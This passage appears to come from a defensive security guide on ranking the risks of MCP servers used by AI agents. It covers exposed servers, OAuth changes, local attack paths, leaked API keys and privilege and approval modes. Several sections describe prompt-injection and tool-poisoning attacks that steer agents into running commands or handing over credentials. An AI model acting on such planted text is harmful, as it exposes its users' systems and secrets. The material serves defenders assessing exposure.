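Most of these OAuth flaws require a victim to click and approve something, whereas an attacker can use a server with no login without a victim's help. Among servers with the same reachability and impact, one with a flawed OAuth login should therefore rank below one with no login and above one whose login has passed a test.

### What Padilla found behind the open ports

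Padilla drew the 640 confirmed servers from four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026, each starting from up to 4,110 candidate addresses. Padilla then tested 414 of the servers with Corvus, a set of automated tests with 34 modules, leaving out the tests that could have overloaded a server. After checking the serious results by hand, Padilla filed 68 security advisories. Nineteen were public when the paper appeared, and the other 49 were still private to give maintainers time to respond.

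The automated results include many more findings, such as possible command injection on 38 servers, where a caller's input could run as a command. Padilla warns that these counts are estimates, because the paper doesn't measure how often each module is wrong. The 68 advisories are stronger evidence, though the person who built the tools also verified the advisories.

Across the 640 servers in the study, Padilla counted 687 tool instances that advertised the ability to run commands on the server's operating system and required no authentication. The count relies on tool names and descriptions, such as `run_command`, and one server may offer several such tools, so it isn't a count of servers open to takeover. The impact also depends on where the commands run. An attacker gains little from a tool that works inside an empty container that the operator deletes after each call, but the same tool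 on a company's main server could expose everything the server's account can read.

An internet-facing server can extend an attacker's reach into a private network. In one published case, a document-processing server called epwforge had a tool that would fetch any web address. Padilla inferred from response times that the tool could contact an internal cloud service that issues credentials and can't be reached directly from the internet. A request to that service took 11.9 seconds, compared with a baseline of 0.3 seconds. The maintainer fixed the problem by limiting the tool to approved sites. In a reach graph, the server needs an edge to every internal service its tools can contact, even those with no public address.

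#### Dangerous servers stayed online longer

Between the third and fourth runs, 41.6% of the servers disappeared. Only 9 of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical disappeared (22%), compared with 184 of the other 423 (43%). A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, although it comes from a single three-day interval.

Padilla suggests that the critical servers stayed online because people were using them for near-production work, but the paper has no evidence about what they were for. The servers rated critical may instead have been more stable to begin with, because a server has to respond reliably before a scanner can find its dangerous tools. Whatever the cause, a team shouldn't rank a dangerous server lower in the hope that it will soon go offline.

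A server that disappears has not necessarily been fixed. The same code can return at a new address with the same weakness, and an inventory would then list it as a new server. A team should therefore close an item only after confirming a repair or a permanent shutdown.

The study has limits beyond its sample. Padilla worked alone, and nobody has yet replicated the results. Padilla tested only HTTP servers on the public internet and acknowledges that most MCP servers may run locally. A team can use the results to decide what to look for on its internet-facing servers, but not to estimate how many problems it will find on its developers' laptops.

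### How MCP's authorisation rules changed

The protocol's login rules have changed with almost every version. Zhou and colleagues trace the changes up to November 2025, and the Model Context Protocol project lists the later ones.

| Version | Change | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authentication for remote servers | The protocol began as a way to connect local tools |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Gives clients and servers a standard way to log users in |
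| June 2025 | Clients must name the server for which they want a token, and servers must check that each token is meant for them | Stops a malicious server from obtaining and reusing a token for another server |
| November 2025 | Clients should preferably identify themselves through a document at a web address | Reduces reliance on open registration |
| July 2026 | Open registration is deprecated; clients must check the login service's identity when its reply includes one | Makes it harder to trick a client into confusing two login services |

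According to Model Context Protocol (2026), attacks that make a client mistake one login service for another are a particular concern for MCP because one client often connects to many servers.

None of these MCP versions requires a server to have a login. Authorisation is "OPTIONAL" in both the March 2025 and July 2026 texts, although Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth 2.1 as mandatory from March 2025. The detailed requirements apply only to servers that choose to support authorisation. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login services, still listed the July revision as current in September 2026. A server can therefore comply with the latest version and let anyone in, so a team can't tell from "supports MCP 2026-07-28" whether a server requires a login.

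Model Context Protocol advises against using the OAuth process for stdio servers, which should take their credentials from the environment instead. The `orders` server in the earlier configuration file gets its database password this way.

The July 2026 revision removed the opening handshake that both large surveys used to confirm MCP servers, and the session identifiers that Zhou and colleagues also searched for. A scanner that relies on either may miss servers that support only the new version. Scanners can instead send a `server/discover` request, which MCP now requires every server to answer.

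### Whether local means safe

Outsiders can't connect to a server that uses stdio, which is partly why the Model Context Protocol recommends stdio for local servers. Developers often treat a server on their own machine as safe because they assume outsiders can't connect to it, but two vulnerabilities from 2025 show how an attacker can reach a local program without connecting to it directly.

#### MCP Inspector

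MCP Inspector, the testing program, includes a local proxy that starts stdio servers on request. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, reports that the vulnerable versions had no authentication between the Inspector's client and this proxy. Any program that could send the proxy a request could make it run commands. The proxy seemed to belong on the ladder's same-machine rung, where a missing login may look acceptable.

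However, a web browser on the same machine runs code from every site the user visits. According to Tenable, the security company that reported the flaw, a developer only had to visit a malicious website for an attacker to take over the workstation. The attacker was on the internet, but the browser sent the request from the developer's own machine. At the time, developers were downloading the Inspector more than 38,000 times a week.

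Attackers can exploit other local HTTP servers through the browser in a similar way. In DNS rebinding, a malicious website changes the network address behind its own name so that the browser treats the local server as part of the site. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires HTTP servers to check the `Origin` header, which identifies the site a browser request comes from. It also recommends authentication for all connections, including local ones. A server on 127.0.0.1 that does neither belongs closer to the internet rung than its address suggests, at least on a machine where someone browses the web.

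#### mcp-remote

Some AI applications can only start local servers. SC Media's *Critical mcp-remote flaw could enable RCE when connecting AI clients* describes mcp-remote as a tool that lets such applications use remote servers anyway. The application starts mcp-remote as a local process, and mcp-remote passes the messages on over the network. An entry for it might look like this:

```
"tickets": {
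  "type": "stdio",
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["mcp-remote", "https://tickets.example.com/mcp"]
}
```

The `npx` command downloads and runs a package. The entry lists its transport as stdio, and the only evidence of a remote server is the web address among the arguments. A script that sorts entries by `type` would put this one in the safest category.

The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, affected users who connected to a malicious server. During login, the server could send mcp-remote a specially written address, and mcp-remote would run part of it as a command on the user's machine. JFrog, the software company that found the flaw, warned that this could lead to a complete takeover. The attacker did not need to open a connection to the user's machine, because mcp-remote had already connected to the server. An attacker who could alter traffic on the user's local network might also have been able to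 exploit the flaw, even if the intended server was legitimate.

The ladder describes who can connect to a server, so it doesn't capture this risk. For each local entry, a team also has to record which outside servers the program contacts and who controls them.

#### The server's own code and the text it receives

A stdio server can itself be malicious. The email package postmark-mcp, described earlier, copied its users' messages to an outside address without needing an open port. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* notes that a stdio server already runs code on the user's machine because the host started it, often with the same rights as the host, and that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox", so it doesn't restrict what the server can do. Security researchers dispute whether the protocol's makers should treat command execution over stdio as a vulnerability, but this doesn't affect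 the ranking because the attacker's reach is the same either way.

An attacker can send requests to a stdio server through the agent, even if the server itself is not malicious. For example, a customer can plant instructions in an order's comment field. A team ranking the `orders` server should therefore list the customer as a possible attacker, even though the server uses stdio and has no open port.

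## Exposed keys and what they open

Someone who copies the database password from the configuration file does not need the agent or its tools, whereas a customer who plants text in an order's comment field can do only what those tools allow. Agents need many such secrets because most services they call use one to identify the caller. CSO Online lists keys for the language model, cloud services and third-party integrations, and the agent needs access to all of these keys.

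Anyone who holds a key can use it from any machine, which is why *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) calls keys bearer secrets. "Key" here covers all such secrets, including passwords and database connection strings, which put an address, username and password in one line. The paper cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 88% of the servers needed credentials, 53% used static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

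### Where keys end up

| Place | Who can read a key there | How the agent can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment block | Anyone who can open the configuration file, and the server that receives the values | A tool that reads files or prints environment variables |
| Server definition, such as a start-up argument | Anyone who can open the file, and often other programs that list running processes | A file or command tool |
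| Markdown instruction file | Anyone with access to the folder or repository, and the model provider | The host includes the file in the model's input |
| `.env` file | Any program running under the user's account, and the whole internet if a web server serves the file by mistake | A file or command tool |
| Log | Anyone with access to the logging system | The host may pass program output to the model |
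| Tool response | The host, the model provider and anyone who can open the conversation history | Directly |

An attacker who can get text into the agent's input can try any route in the last column. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of `printEnv`, a tool that shows the agent every environment variable, including any keys.

Developers often put keys in these places because they are following setup instructions. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, describes setup guides for popular MCP servers that show API keys as start-up arguments or in the environment block (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). The registry mcp.so lets developers publish example configurations, and *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) shows a working GitHub token in one of them.

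In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent can load. They sampled 17,022 skills from one marketplace, ran 3,156 suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake keys, and reviewed the results by hand. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these, 83 were malicious, and the rest leaked credentials through carelessness.

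Debugging output caused 73.5% of the problems in the carelessly written skills. A developer prints a token to check that a script works and forgets to remove the line. When an agent runs the script, the host passes the output to the model, and anyone who can steer the agent can then ask it for the token. One Google Workspace skill printed its access token along with the refresh token that obtains new ones.

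Keys also get copied to other places. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how a key pasted into a prompt ends up in conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. GitGuardian analysed secrets that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware had collected from 6,943 machines and found that each live secret appeared, on average, in about eight places on the same machine. Deleting the copy that a scan found would therefore usually leave others.

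A vault reduces the number of parties that can read a key. The agent names a connection, and a trusted component outside the agent's reach adds the key to the request. Kenney and colleagues tested the vault that their company, Corvic, sells. An authenticated call to GitHub succeeded, and the agent's code could not find the key in its environment, in its own requests or in the files they checked. But the vault did not change the key's permissions, and the threat score for an over-privileged connection fell only from 20 to 15 on their own 25-point scale.

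### Keys readable through an application

An application may reveal a key that no one could find by searching the developer's files. Microsoft found this problem in AutoGen Studio and kagent, which both lack a login by default. A visitor to an exposed copy of AutoGen Studio could read the API keys of linked AI services in plain text.

With kagent, the visitor would ask the agent for the keys. kagent stores its model keys as Kubernetes secrets in Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. Microsoft showed that a user could extract Azure OpenAI keys by chatting with an agent that had access to them. Each application's network settings, which may be in a different file, determine who can read its keys. A team should list each key under every application that can display it and record who can reach those applications.

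Attackers also look for keys in memory. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on decoy servers that the cloud security company set up. Some of the servers ran LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to several model providers and can hold a key for each. Attackers who got in queried the running program for its master key, which was not in any file on the disk.

### A test for a key's weight

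Once a team knows who can read a key, it has to work out what the key is worth to them. An analyst can ask seven questions in this order:

1. **Does the key still work?** Make a harmless authenticated call, such as AWS's `GetCallerIdentity`, which returns only the identity behind the key. If the service rejects the key, take it off the list of open exposures. If no safe test exists, assume that the key works.
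2. **Where does it work from?** Some services accept a key only from a certain network or device. Check whether an attacker who can read the key could also use it.
3. **What may it do?** Get the permissions from the service and list what the key can read, change and run.
4. **What further keys does it unlock?** Look for access to secret stores, the right to create accounts or keys, and the right to change code that runs with greater rights. Repeat question 3 for each new key.
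5. **What can it spend?** Find the limit at which the provider stops the service. An alert doesn't count as a limit.
6. **How long does it last?** Record the expiry date, or "until revoked".
7. **Would anyone notice its use?** Check that a log identifies the key and that someone reads the log.

The first two answers determine whether a given attacker can use the key. The answers to questions 3 to 5 determine the impact that attacker could have, and they become edges and values in the reach graph. Expiry and logging limit how long an attack can continue, so they are most useful for ordering keys with similar impact. This order follows from the argument for ranking by reach, not from data on actual losses.

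Ganesan proposes restricting keys to one device by keeping them in secure hardware, so a thief could not copy them to another machine. Malicious code already on the developer's machine could still send the hardware requests to approve, and the design relies on further checks to refuse them. Ganesan has not yet built a full version.

For question 3, the owner's memory is unreliable. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) found GitHub credentials belonging to a developer of radio-transmitter firmware that many drone and toy makers use. The developer first said the credentials could only read public repositories, but then checked and found that they gave full access, enough to alter the firmware.

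The answer to question 4 can show that a seemingly minor key is serious. The security company Sysdig describes an attacker who found test credentials in public cloud storage. The key did not belong to an administrator, but it let the attacker change the code of a small cloud program that ran with broader rights. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes*, the attacker used that program to create new keys for an administrator account. By Sysdig's count, the attacker moved through 19 identities. An analyst who ranked this key only by its "test" label would have put it near the bottom of the list.

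Logging can help a team cut an attack short, but probably not before the attacker has learned what the key can do. AWS's activity log typically delivers events 5 to 15 minutes after a call, according to CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026).

### Three hard comparisons

The invented keys below differ in ways that can mislead a team that looks only at their names or locations.

| Question | Revoked administrator key in a public repository | Read-only key on a laptop | Model-provider key | Cloud key that can create accounts |
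|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| From where? | Nowhere | Anywhere | Anywhere | Anywhere |
| May do | Nothing | Read customer records | Run models | Create accounts and give them rights |
| Unlocks | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | A key for each new account |
| Can spend | Nothing | Nothing | $500 a month | Up to the company's cloud limits |
| Lasts | Already ended | Until revoked | Until revoked | Until revoked |
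| Noticed? | Rejected calls appear in a log | No | On the monthly bill | In a log that nobody reads |

#### A revoked administrator key or a live read-only key

The read-only key ranks first, even though far fewer people can see it. The revoked key is now useless to an attacker, but someone may have used it earlier to create accounts that still work. The team should search the logs from the period when the key was both public and live. Because that search investigates a possible attack, it shouldn't wait for the key's place in a ranking of open exposures.

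The comparison also holds only if the administrator key in the table was really revoked. Many people delete a leaked key from a page without revoking it. If the administrator key had only been deleted from the latest version of the repository, anyone could recover a working key from an earlier version, and it would rank far above the laptop key.

#### A key that costs money or a key that creates accounts

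The model-provider key has a firm spending limit of $500 a month, so its impact is small and known. The cloud key ranks well above it because an attacker can use the cloud key to create other keys, which may still work after the team revokes the original.

The gap narrows when there is no spending limit. In *LLMjacking in the Wild*, Cabra cites an estimate that an undetected attacker could run up more than $46,000 a day in AI charges. That figure describes a severe case, and Cabra works for Entro, which sells protection for machine credentials. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) reports that the intruder in the attack that began with test credentials started a machine that would have cost $23,600 a month.

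A company that exposes a key may lose more than money. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that someone used a decoy AWS key to power sexual chat bots for paying customers, and that some of the chats involved illegal content. A company whose key was used this way might have to explain to its provider or the police why its account produced those chats.

#### One key in ten servers

Ten servers with the same key expose one set of assets, so the team should count the attacker impact once and rank the key by its most exposed copy. For example, a key with nine copies on locked-down machines and one in a public repository should be ranked as public.

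Raw counts of sightings overstate how many keys are exposed. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* reports 4,700 sightings of OpenAI keys by September 2025, but they came from only 103 different keys, so a list with one line per sighting would be mostly repeats.

Sharing does make a key worse in other ways. It needs every permission that any of the ten servers needs, and the team can't tell from a log which server a thief copied it from. Revoking it closes all ten exposures but also stops all ten servers. A team can avoid the outage by issuing each server its own key before revoking the shared one. If the shared key is already public, though, the outage is probably a smaller loss than leaving the key active during the replacement.

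### How many keys leak and how long they work

GitGuardian scans public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) for secrets, using known key formats and machine learning. The online summary of *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81%. MCP configuration files held 24,008 different secrets, and GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) worked when it found them. Among those, 19.2% were Google API keys and 14% were PostgreSQL connection strings.

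The 8.8% is a minimum because many kinds of secret have no automatic test, and an outside check can fail on a password that works inside the company's network.

It is less clear whether AI-written code leaks more keys. In 2025, 3.2% of commits that credited Anthropic's Claude Code as co-author leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. For much of the year, the Claude Code commits were about twice as long as others, which could explain much of the difference. By December, their leak rate matched that of human-only commits. Chen and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in 72% of the skills with keys written into them, but they don't give the share for skills without such keys, so the figure can't show that AI assistance was the cause.

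Leaked keys tend to keep working. Of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as working in 2022, 64% still worked in January 2026. This share excludes secrets that didn't work when GitGuardian first tested them, so it doesn't apply to all leaked secrets.

In an academic study, Demir and colleagues found similar evidence in a different source. They searched the landing pages of about 10 million websites as a browser loads them, and confirmed 1,748 working keys for 14 services. The keys had been public for an average of 12 months, though the true average could be longer because the researchers looked back at most five years.

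They then emailed the owners and checked daily. After two weeks, the number of exposed keys had fallen by 50%, but the number of working keys by only 26%. By day 172, exposures had risen again from 706 to 1,019, probably because some sites accidentally republished their keys. Keys in agent skills can also remain exposed after removal. Chen and colleagues found that keys developers had removed from their own repositories remained in more than 50 independent copies. A team should therefore close a key's entry only when the service rejects the key.

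### From leak to first use

Several researchers have planted working or decoy keys and waited for someone to use them.

CyberDesserts put AWS keys on a decoy AI server for five days in May 2026. In a larger test, described in *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus put AWS keys in 75 private GitHub repositories and made each repository public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. Codatus plans to sell a service that watches for private repositories becoming public. Cabra's colleagues at Entro posted AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports an experiment by the company Cybenari on code-sharing sites, and ramimac's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* describes a test on GitLab, a smaller rival to GitHub.

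| Source | Location of the key | Start of the clock | First use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberDesserts | `.env` file on an AI server | An attacker reads the file | 30–105 seconds in six cases, 37 minutes in a seventh |
| Codatus | GitHub repositories | The repository becomes public | 6 minutes at the earliest |
| Cabra | GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit | Entro posts the key | 9 minutes at the earliest, 17 on average |
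| ThreatDown | GitHub, PyPI and npm | Cybenari posts the key | 127, 119 and 60 seconds |
| ramimac | GitLab | ramimac posts the key | No attacker seen |

CyberDesserts' times are short partly because they are measured from when an attacker already had the key, while the other times include how long it took someone to find it. Where a key is exposed matters too, since ramimac suspects attackers watch GitHub more closely because it has more users and publishes a live feed of changes.

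The first use of an exposed key isn't always misuse. In the Codatus test, 126 of the 139 outside uses came from one operation that only checked whether the keys worked, and five explored the account. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes an experiment in which almost all the early tests of AWS keys on GitHub came from one company. In CyberWire's *Research Saturday 4.6.24* (2024), the researcher identified the company as a firm that sells scanning for exposed secrets. But attackers also begin with quiet checks. Entro saw one look up the account's spending and another list the available AI models before trying to run any.

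Automatic defences may act too late. GitHub reported the Codatus keys to AWS, which restricted them, but only 4.5 to 9 hours after each repository became public. Making the repository private again didn't stop the keys being used, as 38 of the 139 uses came afterwards. A team that finds a live key in a public place should assume that someone has copied it and revoke it before ranking any exposures.

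These times don't apply to a key on a laptop or in a private repository, because an attacker has to get access first. They also come mainly from AWS keys, which bots can recognise and test easily. A password for an internal database may be public for much longer before anyone works out where to use it.

### What secret scanners leave undone

Many companies already run secret scanners, which are good at finding keys with a distinctive format. TruffleHog, the open-source scanner that Demir and colleagues used, recognises more than 800 types of key and can check whether many of them work. Secret scanners can also read MCP files, although general code-checking tools may not. *Agent Audit* (2026), which describes a scanner for agent applications, notes that the widely used tools Bandit and Semgrep treat such files as opaque data.

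Passwords without a fixed format are harder to find, and so are keys that appear only when software runs. Of the exposures that Demir and colleagues found in JavaScript files, 62% were in bundles assembled by a build tool, so a scan of the original source code could have missed them. Chen and colleagues could identify 76.3% of the leaking skills only by reading the written instructions together with the code. GitGuardian reports that 28% of the incidents it tracked inside companies came only from tools such as Slack and Jira, which a code scan would not cover.

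Better detection would fill some of these gaps, but it would not rank the results. Demir and colleagues checked what each of the 119 working GitHub tokens in their study could access. Some could access no repositories, and one could access 3,496. A scanner would report them all as the same finding, a valid GitHub token.

Sorting keys by whether they work has a similar weakness. GitGuardian estimates that 46% of critical secrets have no automatic validity test, so a team that fixes only confirmed keys would leave those in place. It also estimates that about 10% of working secrets have little impact. The exact shares deserve caution because GitGuardian sells a scoring system as the remedy and uses its own score to decide which secrets count as critical. A team can check the underlying point on its own list by taking ten keys that its scanner rates equally and working out what each one can read,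 change, unlock and spend.

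## Elevated privileges and permissions

A server can have a harmless key and still be dangerous, for example because it runs as the machine's administrator. "Privilege" can mean four different things for an agent's server:

| Kind | Question | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Which operating-system account does the server run under? | A restricted account in a container | root, the administrator account on Linux and macOS |
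| Service permissions | What does its token or service account allow elsewhere? | Reading one table | Administering the whole database |
| Tool power | What can a caller make the server do? | Read one record | Run any command |
| Autonomy | What can the agent do without a person's approval? | Nothing | Everything |

Each of these invented servers is high on only one:

| Server | Account | Service permissions | Tool power | Autonomy |
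|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disk monitor, started with `sudo`, that only reports free space and needs approval for each call | High | Low | Low | Low |
| An order lookup that holds a database administrator's password but needs approval for each read | Low | High | Low | Low |
| A shell in an empty container, with no keys or network, that needs approval for each command | Low | Low | High | Low |
| A reader for a public status page that the agent may call at any time | Low | Low | Low | High |

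Different kinds of privilege matter to different attackers. Let *O* be the set of actions the agent's account allows on the machine, *P* the actions its tokens allow at other services, *T* the actions its tools can carry out when working as intended, and *A* the actions that need no approval.

- An attacker who controls the server's code, for instance through a malicious update, can do anything in *O* ∪ *P*. The code can act without waiting for a tool call, so neither the tool list nor the approval prompts limit it.
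- An attacker who can only plant text for the agent to read can do what is in *T* and also in *O* ∪ *P*. Without a person's approval, the attacker can do only the part of this that is also in *A*.

Planted text could only make the disk monitor report free space, but a malicious update to the monitor would run as root. With a shell tool, planted text could do nearly as much as a malicious update, because *T* then includes nearly everything the account can do. A team that finds `sudo` in a configuration file should therefore check who could change the server's code as well as who could send it a request.

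### What the configuration shows

| Kind | Where to look | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Account | `command` and `args`, including container options | The user named in a container image; `sudo` inside a start-up script |
| Service permissions | Tokens in `env` or `headers` | The rights that the service grants to the token |
| Tool power | Options such as `--read-only`; the reply to `tools/list` | Anything a tool's code does beyond its description |
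| Autonomy | The host's permission settings; `autoApprove` lists | A mode that the user chose for one session |

#### The server's account

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues point out in *AgentBound* (2026) that many stdio servers inherit the host's rights and run without isolation. As a result, even a server with no elevated start command can often read the developer's files, including the SSH keys that give access to other machines.

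A start command can raise those rights. `sudo` runs a program as root unless the entry names another user, and `doas` is a similar tool, according to Splunk's *Linux Doas Tool Execution*. On Windows, `runas` starts a program as a different user, who may or may not be an administrator. An analyst has to check which user the command names, since `sudo -u reports` might give the server fewer rights than the developer has.

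Root access gives an attacker more on a shared machine than on a single-user laptop. On the laptop, the developer's account can already read most of the documents and keys an attacker would want, so root mainly adds the ability to alter system software and turn off security tools. On a shared machine, root also gives access to every other user's files, so a configuration line that grants it should rank higher there.

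A host usually starts servers in the background, where nobody can type a password, so a working `sudo` entry often means the user can run that command as root without one. If that permission covers every command, any program running under the user's account can become root, including an agent's shell tool. Deleting `sudo` from the entry would not remove the permission.

Simple searches for `sudo` can miss commands that run with elevated privileges. The checking rule *SEC422 / MCP-COMMAND-SUDO* flags an entry only if its command is exactly `sudo`, and *SEC446 / MCP-ARGS-SUDO* flags it only if `sudo` is the first argument. Neither would match the full path `/usr/bin/sudo` or a start-up script that calls `sudo` itself. *Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism*, in MITRE ATT&CK's catalogue of attack techniques, recommends watching audit logs for programs whose effective user differs from the user who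 started them, a check that doesn't depend on how a developer wrote the entry.

Containers need a closer look. In this invented entry, Docker starts the server:

```
"reports": {
  "type": "stdio",
  "command": "docker",
  "args": ["run", "-i", "--rm", "-v", "/home/dana:/data", "reports-server"]
}
```

Docker runs the server as root inside the container unless the image or the entry names another user. Root can reach little in an empty container, but the `-v` option here mounts Dana's home folder, so the server can read and change the files in it. Adding `:ro` after `/data` would prevent changes, but the server could still read any keys in the folder. If an entry mounts Docker's control socket, a team should treat the server as root on the host machine, because a program that controls Docker can usually start a new container with any host folder mounted.

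#### Permissions at the far end

A configuration file can show that a server has a token, but the service determines what the token allows. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* describes Copilot plugins that log in to another company's product with a username and password. An administrator creates the service account for this login in the other product, so its permissions are recorded there, not in the plugin's settings.

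Permissions also change after a team has checked them. *Privilege Escalation via Scope Creep*, from the security nonprofit OWASP, describes how people widen an agent's narrow or temporary permissions, for convenience or by accident, until the agent has administrative rights. The entry in the configuration file can stay the same while the permissions grow. A team should date each record of a token's permissions and check the service again before reusing an old ranking.

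#### Tools and approvals

Most configuration files don't list a server's tools. The team can request the list from the server, but the server's developer supplies the descriptions in it. Padilla's count of command-running tools also relied on developers' descriptions. A tool called `convert_image` might start a shell, which only the source code or a test would reveal.

An agent's autonomy usually depends on the host's settings. Claude Code Docs' *Choose a permission mode* describes several modes. In Manual mode, the user has to approve most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In auto mode, the default in recent versions, a second model checks actions in the user's place. In `bypassPermissions` mode, almost everything runs without a prompt, and the documentation recommends this mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines. A user can choose a mode on the command line,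 so a restrictive settings file doesn't prove that every session is restricted.

Deny rules, which block particular tools or calls, apply in all these modes. Claude Code Docs note that Claude Code, rather than the model, enforces permission rules. A blocked call therefore stays blocked even if some text persuades the model to attempt it.

Some MCP files contain their own approvals. *SEC549 / MCP-AUTOAPPROVE-SUDO* flags an `autoApprove` list that includes `Bash(sudo:*)`, which lets an agent run commands as root without asking. By contrast, Glama's *cursor_admin_mcp* describes a server that can run any command as root or as a Windows administrator, but shows the user the exact command each time and stops if the user declines.

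### What one approval covers

*MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a test that the security company Ox Security reported in September 2026. A malicious MCP server asked for access to a harmless file, and the user of Claude Code approved it with an "always allow" permission. The server then requested sensitive files, including `.env`, where developers often keep keys, and received them without another prompt.

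According to Ox, Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour once a user grants "always allow". Anthropic also said the model's ability to spot malicious content is a best-effort aid, not a security boundary. The test used Claude Haiku 3.5, an old and small model. A newer model might refuse more of the requests, but the saved permission would be just as broad.

*Rule grammar*, an unofficial set of notes on Claude Code's settings, helps explain the result. It describes MCP rules that name either one tool or a whole server. Such a rule would cover every file the tool can open, even if the user meant only one.

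According to Claude Code Docs' *Configure permissions*, choosing "don't ask again" in Claude Code permanently approves a particular shell command in one repository, but approves file edits only until the session ends. Claude Code saves the permanent approvals in a settings file, usually `.claude/settings.local.json`, so a team can include them in its search.

Ox and Anthropic disagree about who should prevent this outcome, but their disagreement doesn't affect the ranking. Once a user chooses "always allow", the reach graph needs an edge from the agent to everything the approved tool can do. How much reach the approval added in Ox's test depends on where the server ran, which Muncaster doesn't specify. A malicious server on the user's own machine could probably have read `.env` without going through the agent. A broad approval matters more when the server is remote, or when it is legitimate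 and the attacker can only plant text.

Asking users to approve every action doesn't guarantee careful decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts and stop paying close attention over time. Many of those requests probably deserved approval, so the figure doesn't measure mistakes, but an attacker's request would arrive among many harmless ones. A team can lower its estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed when prompts are required, but it should leave the impact rating unchanged, because one careless approval can let the attack have its full effect.

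### How common broad rights are

CSO Online reports that researchers found MCP servers with `sudo`, `doas` or `runas` in their start commands. Developers had added administrator rights to make their work easier, and nobody removed them afterwards. The article gives no count, so a team can't tell from it how common such servers are.

The article attributes this pattern to IDEsaster, security researcher Ari Marzouk's name for more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI coding tools. The Hacker News (2025) describes a different problem. Marzouk combined prompt injection with legitimate features of code editors to steal data or run code. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Cline, and 24 of the flaws had CVE identifiers by December 2025. Marzouk told the news site that "multiple universal attack chains affected each and every AI IDE tested". (An IDE is a program for writing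 and testing code.)

Attacks like these don't need `sudo`, because the editor already has the developer's rights. According to CSO Online, the makers of these products had treated old editor features as safe, but an agent could now use them without asking. A team assessing a coding agent should therefore count the editor's own features among the agent's tools. IDEsaster is good evidence about tool power and autonomy, but not about how often developers write elevated start commands.

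#### Faults in server code

For *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,899 open-source MCP servers and checked code with SonarQube, a general-purpose analysis tool. They report vulnerabilities in 42 servers, or 7.2%. That percentage implies a total of about 580 servers, so it appears to cover less than a third of the collection. The most common problem was exposed credentials, found in 3.6% of servers, while 1.4% lacked access control.

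Bühler and colleagues cite this work as evidence of "widespread over-privileged servers", but a missing access check doesn't mean a server has unnecessary rights, and 1.4% isn't widespread. The clearest examples of broad rights are in the notes Hasan and colleagues made while installing servers. A server for Apple Notes required access to the whole disk, and one for the game engine Godot automatically approved sensitive operations such as stopping a project.

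mcp-scan, a scanner made for MCP servers, flagged neither. It reads tool descriptions and not source code. It did report possible tool poisoning, meaning harmful instructions hidden in a tool's description, in 5.5% of the 73 servers it scanned, which is four servers. A clean result from such a scanner says little about a server's rights.

#### What servers can touch

In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) searched the code of 2,562 servers for calls that use four kinds of resource. Bühler and colleagues instead used language models to list the capabilities of the 296 most-starred GitHub servers that they could download.

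| Resource | Li and colleagues | Bühler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,438 servers (56%) | 83.1% make outgoing connections |
| System, such as processes and environment variables | 1,237 (48%) | 79.6% read environment variables; only a small minority run system commands |
| Files | 613 (24%) | 74.1% read files; 49.3% write them |
| Computer memory, such as memory shared between programs | 25 (1%) | No separate category |

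The two studies' figures for file access differ widely, as do their samples and methods. A search for known calls can miss file access through an unfamiliar library, while a language model may list a capability that the server doesn't need. The true share could lie between the two figures, but neither study is enough to determine it.

Li and colleagues also suggest that less popular servers are riskier, because servers with 0–10 stars account for 1,837 of the calls they counted. But that number may be high only because many servers have few stars. The totals in their breakdown by category add up to 2,617, close to the number of servers in the study, so they may be counts of servers rather than calls. This evidence doesn't justify ranking a server higher because it has few stars.

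Both studies measure access, and neither measures excess. A weather server has to use the network, and a document converter has to read documents.

### When broad rights are justified

Some jobs need broad permissions. A backup server has to read everything it backs up, and a tool for repairing machines may need root. In other cases, the job is narrow but the operating system offers no narrower permission. The Apple Notes server needs to read only one database, but the way it reads that database requires full disk access on macOS.

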